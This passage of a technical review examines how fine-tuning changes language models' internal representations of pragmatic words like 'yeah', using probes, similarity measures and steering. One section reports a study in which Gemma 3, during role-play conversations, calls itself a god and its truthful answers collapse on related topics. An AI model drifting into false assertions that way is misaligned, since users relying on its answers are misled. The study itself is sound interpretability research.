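The baseline averaged word vectors from GloVe, a table with one fixed vector per word. It averaged the current utterance and the earlier ones separately, but otherwise ignored word order. It scored 74.5% across the eight tasks. The encoder states of the three large models scored 73.6%, 74.0% and, for the transformer, 65.0%. Joining the encoder states to averages of the models' own word vectors raised the scores to between 74.7% and 75.9%, at most 1.4 points above GloVe.

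The dialogue-act task helps explain why the baseline was so strong. Its labels combine the act with a subject, as in "hotel-inform" or "taxi-request", so words such as "hotel" and "taxi" reveal much of the answer. GloVe reached 91.6% on this task, compared with 90.0% for the best encoder. Distinguishing two uses of "yeah" would be a harder test for a word average, since the word is the same in both.

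As a control, Saleh and colleagues also trained a second copy of each model on conversations whose utterances they had put in random order. Each utterance stays intact and each conversation keeps its vocabulary and topic, so a model can still learn that "yeah" is common and that "but" often follows it within an utterance. It can't learn that "yeah" tends to come after a statement, or that a story resumes after "uh-huh". If both copies improve equally over the base model, the improvement came from the words, while any extra improvement in the copy trained on ordered conversations came from the order of the turns.

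Shuffling lowered the average probing score by less than two points in five of the six models and raised it by 0.1 points in the sixth. Saleh and colleagues concluded that the models made little use of turn-taking. But scores for sentiment, which the data set labels turn by turn, fell by 2.5 to 6.8 points in all six models. Scores for topic, which hardly depends on order, stayed the same or rose.

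The shuffled models also predicted normal conversations less well. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points, for example from 16.5 to 19.6 in the large recurrent model with attention. The researchers called the difference minor, but it adds 0.05 to 0.17 to the loss per token. In the earlier invented example, distinguishing acknowledging from agreeing uses of "yeah" reduced the loss by only 0.007. The models evidently learned something from the order of turns, and most of the eight tasks detected it poorly.

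Training can also improve a model's output without making information easier to decode from its representations. *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information* (Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar, 2021) compared encoders with random weights to the same encoders after training on PersonaChat, a collection of chats between people playing assigned characters. One probe predicted how far into the conversation the model was, and another identified a moderately common word. The probes were scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

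| Encoder | Position, untrained → trained | Word, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional recurrent | 37.0 → 57.2 | 43.5 → 39.7 |
| Transformer | 53.0 → 40.7 | 35.9 → 46.2 |

Training on the same conversations made position harder to decode from the transformer and easier to decode from the other encoder. Yet the transformer generated the replies that overlapped most with the real ones.

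These models were tiny by current standards, and the larger ones had been pretrained on little besides Wikipedia before they were trained on dialogue. Their scores are weak evidence about LLaMA-3, but the shuffling control would work just as well today. A researcher could fine-tune one copy of a causal model on Switchboard in its original order and another on the same calls with the turns shuffled, then probe both at "yeah" in normal conversations. The comparison should also include the base model, because training on shuffled turns may teach a model to disregard earlier ones. Part of the gap between the copies would then come from the harm done by shuffling rather than the benefit of the original order.

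### What fine-tuning did to BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answer questions about a passage, and analyse the grammatical relations in a sentence. They then trained new probes for eight linguistic features, including parts of speech and which expressions refer to the same thing.

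The features remained after fine-tuning. The largest fall in F1 was 2.9 points, and most were below 1.5, whereas a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the original. The largest rise, 4.4 points, was for phrase structure after training on grammatical relations. Other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often ignore syntax and rely on shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues therefore suggested that the models keep the linguistic information but do not always use it for their predictions.

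To find out where the vectors had changed, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair among 5,000 tokens in the original and fine-tuned models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean the tokens had kept the same arrangement. The changes were mostly in the upper layers. After training on sentence pairs, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last of the 12 layers. Training on question answering changed the arrangement little up to layer 7, but training on grammatical analysis changed it from about layer 4 or 5.

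The vectors also changed more for text like the fine-tuning data than for Wikipedia sentences. If the same is true of fine-tuning on conversation, a researcher who tested only prose would underestimate how much the vectors change for conversation.

*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) showed that information can seem new after fine-tuning because it has moved to a different token. BERT puts a special token at the start of its input, and classifiers normally use that token's final hidden state. After fine-tuning on grammaticality judgments, probes of the special token became better at detecting sentences with two words swapped. In the upper half of the network, the gain averaged 4.7 points for BERT and 5.4 for RoBERTa.

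When the researchers averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead, the gains shrank to 1.5 and 1.7 points. Averaging in the original models nearly always worked at least as well as using the special token in the fine-tuned models, so much of the information was already in the sentence's other tokens before fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, fine-tuning also spread the special token's attention over more of the sentence in the last three layers, which would help it gather that information.

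Before fine-tuning, the hidden states of the preceding turn might already contain the evidence that a "yeah" expresses agreement, and fine-tuning might only bring that evidence to the hidden state at "yeah". A researcher who probed only "yeah" would mistake this for new information. Probing the preceding tokens as well, both before and after fine-tuning, would guard against this mistake.

Fine-tuning on film-review sentiment lowered the special token's swapped-word scores by 4.6 points in BERT and 7.2 in RoBERTa. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether fine-tuning had removed the information or made it inaccessible to a linear probe.

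The warning about pooling applies to any model. The BERT studies are a weaker guide to which layers change in causal models, because those studies added a new output layer and trained it on labels for one task. Fine-tuning a causal model on conversation keeps its existing output layer and objective, and computes a loss at many positions in the text. Recent evidence from causal models agrees more with the BERT studies' finding that fine-tuning preserves features than with their finding that it mainly changes the upper layers.

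### Authorship and negation in current models

That evidence comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026), which compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The models have 4 to 12 billion weights and include two sizes of Gemma 3 and one each of Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on assistant dialogues, which uses the same next-token loss as fine-tuning on telephone calls would. Later stages use other losses to reward preferred or correct answers.

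The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and English statements as true or false. Neither task is pragmatic, since neither concerns a word's function in conversation. The study is still relevant because it measured the models' representations and their answers on the same items before and after training.

For authorship, Laubrock scored each text by the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). He then computed a sensitivity from the AUC, with AI texts as the label to detect:

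d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The function z converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, and an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1. A negative d′ means human texts tended to get the higher "AI" scores. Leaning towards "human" for every text doesn't lower a model's d′, because d′ depends only on how the model ranks the texts.

Linear probes at two thirds of the models' depth separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was plainly in the text. The models barely used it in their answers, which were often near chance and sometimes clearly below it.

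Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in d′ was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that started at chance, this change would lower the AUC from 0.5 to about 0.4. The mean was −0.29 when two other prompt wordings were included. However, the results for individual models and text types varied a good deal with the wording.

For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training mostly had the opposite effect. Probes identified the true statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, both before and after post-training. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also answered perfectly, though post-training made OLMo 3's answers somewhat worse. Other base models answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers. The table shows the sensitivity of the answers for two models whose developers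 released a checkpoint after each stage.

| Judgment | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Truth of negated statements | OLMo 2 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statements | Apertus 1.5 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

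In all four rows, nearly all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. Exceptions elsewhere included one version of OLMo 3 whose judgments of chat messages declined only during preference training.

Laubrock also applied probes trained on the old models to the new ones, after standardising each model's vectors separately. At the tokens of the authorship texts, these probes lost on average no more than 0.15 in d′ at any depth. Many of them were at their maximum score, so the test could detect a loss mainly on the chat messages, where the largest loss was 0.16. At the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. Probes trained on the new models could still decode authorship there, but in four of the six model families they did so less well than before on at least one type of text.

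Probing at the text tokens suggests that post-training changed how the model uses the information, while probing at the last token suggests that it also moved the information to other directions and sometimes made it harder to decode.

Exchanging parts between the base and fine-tuned versions gave similar but less clear results. At layer 16 of 32 in OLMo 2 and Apertus, swapping the hidden states of an authorship text hardly affected the answer, but swapping those at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions' answers.

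For negated statements in OLMo 2, however, inserting the fine-tuned model's hidden states for the statement itself into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. Supervised fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the result. The corresponding peaks for the other three models he examined were between 19% and 45%. A change of readout therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement, although perfect probe scores before and after fine-tuning might suggest that it does.

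The location of the changed weights also differed from the BERT results. A hybrid Apertus with the base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 had a d′ of 0.59 on the textbook summaries, somewhat above the base model's 0.43. The reverse hybrid had a d′ of −0.50. For negation, the decisive layers were about 9 to 16. Some hybrids scored higher or lower than both the base and fine-tuned models, so these experiments locate the change only roughly. Still, they don't fit the view that fine-tuning mainly affects the top layers.

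Another probe explains how a base model could get negation backwards while a probe got it right. Laubrock trained it on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, its d′ was −1.28 and −1.43. He takes this to mean that the probe's direction reflected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 0.69 and 3.05. A researcher could similarly train a probe on acknowledging and agreeing uses of the marker "right" and apply it to "yeah". If the probe worked better on "yeah" after fine-tuning, the model would have come to represent the function more similarly across words.

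### Two thousand labelled examples

These comparisons can't show which part of post-training caused the changes. A search of the data for OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true and none to judge authorship, which fits the idea that models improve at the tasks they are trained on. To test this directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 dialogues from that data, with or without 1,994 added authorship judgments of news texts. Each judgment ended with the answer "KI" or "Mensch", so the model was trained to predict the labels as next tokens. The table gives the sensitivity of the models' answers after fine-tuning.

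| Test texts | Dialogues only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news data | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but lowered its accuracy on chat messages to below chance. Yet new probes fitted after this training separated the chat messages about as well (d′ of 1.32) as probes did in the base model (1.42). Probes fitted to the base model also worked almost as well on the trained model when applied at the tokens of the texts.

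The fine-tuned models' failure on chat messages suggests that training connected their answers to a signal the base model already represented, and that the answers followed this signal even where it was misleading. Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model, before any of this fine-tuning, and applied it to the chats. The probe ranked them backwards (d′ = −0.44) because features typical of AI-written news were more typical of human chat messages. Across the 300 messages, the probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

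This is good evidence that a small amount of next-token training can change a readout, but recordings of conversations contain no authorship labels. Training on 20,000 dialogues without these labels left the answers close to the base model's. It also did not reproduce the decline seen after the official fine-tuning on about 940,000 conversations, and the cause of that decline remains unknown.

Adding 2,000 labelled examples of "yeah" to the training data might teach a model to answer explicit questions about the word's function without changing how it replies to the word in conversation.

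### Pragmatic explanations at each stage of training

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to pragmatic meaning. They gave models a short scene, an opening remark and two possible replies that made much the same point in different ways. For example, one colleague asks another, "Are you going to the gym?" The other could admit to having slacked off lately, or could reply, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model had to explain the intention behind one reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept only the 650 pairs they all approved.

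The study covered 22 models, counting each stage of training separately. GPT-4.1 scored their explanations against the references. Base models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6 out of 10, and preference-tuned models generally scored 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also chose the better of two explanations from different training stages, and the table shows how often the later stage won for five of the models.

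| Model | Supervised over base | Preference-tuned over supervised | Preference-tuned over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

Versions from later training stages nearly always beat earlier ones. The exception is OLMo 2 32B, whose base version beat its supervised version by 56.7% to 43.2%. For three of the five models, the preference stage produced a larger gain than the supervised stage. The preference stage trains a model to favour the better of two answers, so its gains are not evidence about next-token fine-tuning.

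Human raters agreed reasonably well with GPT-4.1 on a sample (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.56 and 0.73). The explanations probably improved, but this doesn't show what changed inside the models.

A base model might fail to explain the joking reply about Fridays because its hidden states contain no usable sign of the joke, in which case fine-tuning created one. The sign might instead be present but hard for later layers to extract, and fine-tuning might have made it more accessible. Or the base model might represent the joke clearly but continue the prompt with a paraphrase because it has had little training in writing explanations, in which case fine-tuning changed how the model uses that representation. Any of these changes would raise the score, and Yu and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their results can't show which one occurred.

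A model can even get a higher rating by writing less. In one scene, a painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the second possible reply includes the words "I'll move it now". The base version of OLMo 2 7B wrongly wrote that this reply did not necessarily offer help. The supervised version did not interpret that reply at all. The researchers rated its explanation higher, partly because it avoided the mistake, but the omission is not evidence that its hidden states represented the reply any better.

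The base models' results count against the idea that post-training created the ability from nothing. Some of their explanations received full marks, although the average of 6 excludes answers that GPT-4.1 judged to be nonsense. Yu and colleagues also gave base models a yes-or-no test of implied meaning. The three OLMo 2 models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for GPT-3 in a 2023 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues. These models therefore had some pragmatic information that affected their answers before any separate fine-tuning on dialogue.

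Laubrock and Yu et al. both used the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, which makes a more direct test possible. Many of the reference explanations note when a reply is sarcastic. A researcher could train a probe for sarcasm on the base model at the end of each reply, apply it unchanged to the supervised and preference-tuned versions, and then train new probes on those versions. If the old probe did equally well at every stage while the explanations improved, the change would lie later in the model than the point probed. If only the new probes improved, post-training would have made sarcasm easier to decode at that point.

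## Why the geometry of vectors can mislead about meaning

Comparisons of a base model with a fine-tuned one often rely on distances between hidden states. K-means and t-SNE use these distances, and any claim that fine-tuning moved the vectors for "yeah" a long way or hardly at all is based on them too. But distances mostly reflect whatever varies most among the vectors, which may not be what the model's output depends on.

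Suppose the hidden state at "yeah" consists of two numbers. The first is 10 in talk about houses and −10 in talk about anything else. The second is 1 when "yeah" acknowledges and −1 when it agrees. If all four combinations are equally common, the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so topic accounts for 99% of the total variance and the function of "yeah" for 1%. But the next layer can multiply the first number by 0.1 and the second by 1, so that both affect its output equally. A feature's share of the variance depends on the scale of its numbers, and the next layer's weights can undo any difference in scale.

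### Easy and hard features

Training can produce this imbalance by itself. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to give two answers about each list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy answer was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd, which requires knowing all four. By the end of training, the network gave both answers correctly for every new list.

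The researchers then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's states from each feature's value, and compared the remaining error with the total variance. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases*, their review of the experiment. The network used both features, since shifting the hidden states along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature and left its other answer unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one.

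Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spreads the relevant variation over patterns that a regression on the final answer misses. Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them.

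Since PCA drops the directions with little variance, it can discard a hard feature entirely. When the researchers kept only two components, the network's easy answers were still all correct, but its hard answers were at chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features pushed the hard one into later components. Wang and colleagues kept 100 components before they clustered their markers. That is far more than two, but nobody knows how many features in a language model account for more variance than pragmatic function does. Standardising the coordinates first, as they did, doesn't remove the risk, because a feature spread over many coordinates still produces a large component.

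Representational similarity analysis has a related weakness. Researchers using this method measure the distances between inputs in each of two models and correlate them, much as Merchant and colleagues did for BERT. In the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues review, a network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on hard tasks even looked more like networks that computed easy features from the same inputs than like others trained on the same hard tasks. Fine-tuning could therefore add or destroy a distinction between two uses of "yeah" even when the correlation between the base and fine-tuned models is high.

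Pragmatic function may well be a hard feature in this sense, but this is an inference, because none of these experiments involved conversation. A model gets a word's identity directly from its table of starting vectors, but whether "yeah" signals agreement depends on what the other speaker has just said, whose turn it is to speak and what the two already disagree about. The effect of one cue can also depend on another, and some functions are much rarer than others. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, took up more variance near the output than features with two values, such as singular or plural. The function of "yeah" has only a handful of possible values, compared with many thousands for the next token, so it may take up less variance near the output.

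In the same transformer experiments, however, sentence structure dominated the last layer of the encoder, the part that processes the input, and the identity of the nouns dominated only near the output. In some of the simpler networks, a common training method combined with dropout even reversed the preference for easy features. Function could therefore have a larger share of the variance in a language model's middle layers. A researcher could test this by running the same regression, layer by layer, on labelled occurrences of "yeah".

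### A few dominant dimensions

Sometimes one or two coordinates are so large that they determine nearly every distance between vectors. Suppose four occurrences of "yeah" have the following hidden states, where the first number is unrelated to the word's function.

| Occurrence | Function | Hidden state | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acknowledging | (50, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| B | Acknowledging | (60, 1) | (1, 1) |
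| C | Agreeing | (50, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | Agreeing | (60, −1) | (1, −1) |

A is 10 units from B, which has the same function, and only 2 from C, which doesn't. Cosine similarity is hardly more useful, since it is above 0.999 for every pair. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (x − μ) / σ

The means here are 55 and 0, and the standard deviations are 5 and 1. After standardising, A is 2 units from both B and C, so function and the other property count equally. But if the states had a third number that varied randomly between 0.001 and −0.001, standardising would give this noise the same weight as function.

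In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found such dominant dimensions in GPT-2, BERT and two other models. When they removed one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's second-to-last layer and recomputed the cosine similarities between words, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero in GPT-2's final layer barely changed the model's predictions. Standardising the dimensions brought the similarities between words closer to human ratings in nearly every layer.

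In many newer models, the dominant dimensions help predict the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, identified 12 dimensions with extreme values in the final layer of Llama-3 8B. Setting these to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.2% to 41.8%, while removing 12 random dimensions changed it by no more than 0.1 points. The dominant dimensions mainly favour very common tokens, such as "in" and the comma. In Gemma 9B, removing the dominant dimensions lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Distances between final-layer vectors for "yeah" may therefore partly reflect how strongly the model expects a common token next, which the model uses for prediction but which isn't the pragmatic function of "yeah".

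Models also differ in how extreme these values are. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. If Qwen-3 8B resembles its smaller predecessor, this difference could help explain why standardising and reducing the vectors reversed Wang and colleagues' silhouette result for Qwen-3 but not their English result for LLaMA-3. Confirming this would require inspecting Qwen-3's own activations.

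### What similar representations imply

Researchers often summarise the resemblance between two models' hidden states in a single score. A popular one is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which runs from 0 to 1. Let X be a table of one model's hidden states, with a row for each occurrence of "yeah" and the average subtracted, and let Y be the same table for the other model. Then

CKA = Tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖), with K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ

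K_X is the matrix of dot products between all pairs of hidden states, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that linear CKA equals the normalised agreement between linear readouts from two models, averaged over all possible targets. Each target assigns a value to every occurrence, and each readout is the best linear fit to that target under a penalty on large weights. The average therefore includes every arbitrary labelling of the occurrences, although a researcher interested in pragmatic function cares about only one.

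The invented states for topic and function, which are (±10, ±1) in the base model, show how much this can matter. If fine-tuning erases function and leaves (±10, 0), CKA is 0.99995, although no probe could recover the function. If fine-tuning instead exchanges the two properties' scales, giving (±1, ±10), CKA drops to 0.02, yet a probe can still read both properties perfectly, and a matching change in the readout would keep the output the same.

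Harvey and colleagues also analysed the Procrustes distance, which is the distance left between two sets of vectors after one is rotated and reflected to match the other as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the average difference between the two models' readouts is also small. With both sets scaled to the same total size, a distance of 0.1 limits the average squared difference to 0.02, out of a possible 2. The converse holds only if the two models differ in few dimensions. The guarantee covers only the average over targets, so the readout of a single target can still change greatly. In the example, erasing function produces a Procrustes distance of just 0.1.

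A stronger guarantee comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Usable information is the information that a chosen class V of predictors, such as linear ones, can extract:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here Z is the hidden state and Y is the label. The first term is the lowest loss that any predictor in V can reach without the hidden state, and the second is the lowest loss with it. Suppose that some map in V converts the first model's hidden states exactly into the second's, another does the reverse, and chaining two maps in V always gives a map in V. Then predictors in V can do every task equally well from either model's hidden states, provided that the input determines the correct answer.

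This result gives the right answer in both invented cases. When fine-tuning exchanges the scales, a linear map recovers each model's states from the other's, so the guarantee applies despite the CKA of 0.02. When fine-tuning erases function, no map can recover the missing number from the fine-tuned model's states, so the guarantee does not apply. But those states still predict 99% of the variance in the base model's states, so a researcher who accepted "nearly lossless" would miss the loss of the one property of interest.

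Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They trained a small map, called a stitcher, to connect one model's hidden states to another model's classifier. When the two models' hidden states were almost perfectly similar, the stitched model almost always kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity reached that level too, because models can discard different irrelevant details and still do the same task. Stitching often worked in only one direction, so researchers need to test both. The experiments included no transformers or language models.

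The guarantee is about what a suitable readout could extract, but a model's actual readout may do something else. For example, Laubrock's post-trained models kept most of the information about who wrote a text but answered differently.

Models with similar output can have very different hidden states. If two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities everywhere and their vectors fill the available dimensions, their final-layer states must be linear transformations of each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this need not hold when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They constructed pairs of models by rearranging which output vectors lie next to each other and then lengthening all of them. As the vectors get longer, the difference in the models' predictions shrinks towards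 zero, but their hidden states remain far from being linear transformations of each other. The arrangement of the vectors for "yeah" could therefore change a lot while the model's predictions after it barely change.

### Directions that change over a conversation

Even within one model, a direction that separates two properties in short texts may fail in a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with the 27-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with "Yes" and with "No" as its answer. From the hidden states at the answer, they trained a linear probe to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then summarised its performance by a margin:

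margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

The sum runs over the questions, and φ is the probe's score for "true". A negative margin means false answers tend to score higher than true ones.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user says it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. By the end of the exchange, the margin on new science questions had turned negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the new probe had to recognise true answers in both situations.

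They then replayed two prepared conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The accuracy of the model's answers also fell, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions.

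Gemma had not written either conversation, but a live version of the one about consciousness had a similar effect. When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the margin swung with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories changed it much less. The researchers conclude that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing, and see no need to assume a lasting change of belief. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

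In these tests, the probe's direction stayed fixed while the hidden states of true and false answers swapped positions along it. One could say that the meaning of the direction changed, or that the direction had always tracked something other than truth, perhaps what the current character would sincerely assert. The experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions. They also cover few conversations, and because the researchers recorded the hidden states after the answer, they could not easily check whether those states influence what the model says.

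The finding suggests that a probe for pragmatic function fitted on isolated utterances may not be reliable in whole conversations. Suppose such a probe distinguishes two equally common functions of "yeah" with 75% accuracy on isolated utterances but 35% after fifty turns. Reversing every answer would give 65% accuracy on the late turns, so the hidden states still contain information about the function. A new probe fitted on late turns would show how much. The same problem could distort a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. If training on conversation made the hidden states depend more on earlier turns, the old probe could do worse on the fine-tuned model because that model used context better.

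Whether sound travels through a vacuum doesn't depend on the conversation, so a reversed margin is an error by the probe, but the function of "yeah" does depend on it, and a good representation of that function has to change with context. Researchers therefore need labels for each "yeah" where it occurs, early and late in the conversation, to tell whether a state changed with the function or for some other reason.

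### Whether a vector can settle pragmatic meaning

Suppose a researcher avoided all these problems and found a direction that reliably separated "yeah" used to agree from "yeah" used to acknowledge. Whether the model represented agreement would still be a philosophical question.

Lampinen and colleagues adopt a standard from work on the brain, under which a pattern of activity counts as a representation to the extent that researchers can reliably decode its content and that changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected. Decoding alone would be too weak a standard. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that ties representation to carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. By that test, a hidden state would represent nearly everything one could work out from the text.

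The best argument for adding the second condition is that representations then explain what a system does, including its mistakes. Suppose a speaker says "yeah" only to acknowledge what was said, but the model's state at that word lies among its states for agreement, and the model continues as if both speakers held the same opinion. We can then say that the model misrepresented the "yeah", which predicts that moving the state toward those for acknowledgment would correct the reply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by Harding, which requires that the system use the information for a particular task and allows for misrepresentation. The paper objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about what a system represents less general. A state at "yeah" might count as representing agreement when the model continues a phone call but not when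 it answers a linguist's question.

Whether information can be decoded also depends on the decoder. Homomorphic encryption lets people compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted states determine the result, but nobody can read them without the key. Lampinen and colleagues use this example to show that a system can compute with information that no straightforward probe would find. The decoding condition is therefore better for establishing that something is a representation than for ruling it out.

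The other view starts from what makes a "yeah" an agreement. Gvoždiak describes a tradition in which syntax concerns how signs relate to each other, semantics how they relate to what they stand for, and pragmatics how they relate to their users. In the branch that follows the philosopher Paul Grice, what a speaker means depends on what the speaker intends the listener to recognise. Wang and colleagues describe backchannels as a way to negotiate common ground, the things speakers take each other to know and accept. Two people share common ground, and a "yeah" can change it only if both treat the "yeah" as changing it.

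The strongest argument for this view needs no assumptions about minds or machines. Two telephone calls can have identical transcripts up to and including a "yeah", even though the speaker means to agree in one and is only being polite in the other. A causal model computes the same hidden state at that point in both transcripts, so the state can't distinguish agreement from politeness. The speakers can sort it out later, because if one says "but you agreed", the other can answer "no, I was just listening".

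No vector makes a "yeah" an agreement, and nothing in a listener's brain does either. The listener has only the words, the tone and what he knows about the speaker, so he can mistake politeness for agreement. When he does, we would still say that he represented the speaker as agreeing, and that he was wrong. A hidden state could represent agreement in the same fallible way.

A defender of the second view might answer that the listener takes part in the practice of agreeing and disagreeing, while a language model has only learned about it from text. Gvoždiak cites a reply by Reto Gubelmann, who holds that the norms of a speech community give words their meaning, and that these norms leave traces in text that a model can learn from. Gvoždiak thinks that theories built around human speakers fit language models poorly, and favours approaches that treat machines as possible partners in communication.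 It is also unclear why taking part should be necessary, since a bystander can represent two strangers as having made a bargain without being bound by it.

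## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. They could predict from the models' hidden states when a human listener would backchannel. They attached a small component that made this prediction during a conversation and forced a backchannel whenever the probability passed a threshold. Human raters judged the results on par with real backchannels. The hidden states therefore held useful information about timing, but the added component acted on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original models used that information.

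Researchers can find out what a model uses by removing a direction from a hidden state, pushing the state along a direction, or replacing the state with one from another run.

### Removing, steering and patching

Removal deletes the part of a hidden state h that lies along the direction a probe has found. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

The rest of the state stays the same, as do the text, the weights and the states at other tokens in that layer. With real hidden states, researchers usually subtract the average state first. If the output changes, it depended on the deleted part. But almost any damage to a hidden state can change the output, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the change with the change from removing random components of the same size. If the output doesn't change, the model didn't need that direction at that token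 and layer, but it may still use the same information from another direction or token.

Steering adds a vector to the state and leaves the original state in place underneath:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is often the average state for one function minus the average for another, and α scales it. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) uses this formula to shift a speech model from talking to listening when the user starts to speak. A positive result shows that moving the state along v can change the output. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on such movement, because a large α can produce states that never occur in ordinary use. A negative result may occur because α was too small or because later layers don't use that direction.

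The label on a steering vector can also be misleading. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), vectors built from emotional recordings were supposed to make a speech model sound sad, angry, happy or surprised. Only the "sad" vector reached its target, scoring 0.650 against 0.448 for real sad recordings. The "angry" vector got a quarter of the way to the level of real anger, and its speech was more likely to sound happy than to convey any other wrong emotion. Four random vectors had almost no effect, so the emotion vectors' effects depended on their particular directions, but those effects often didn't match the labels.

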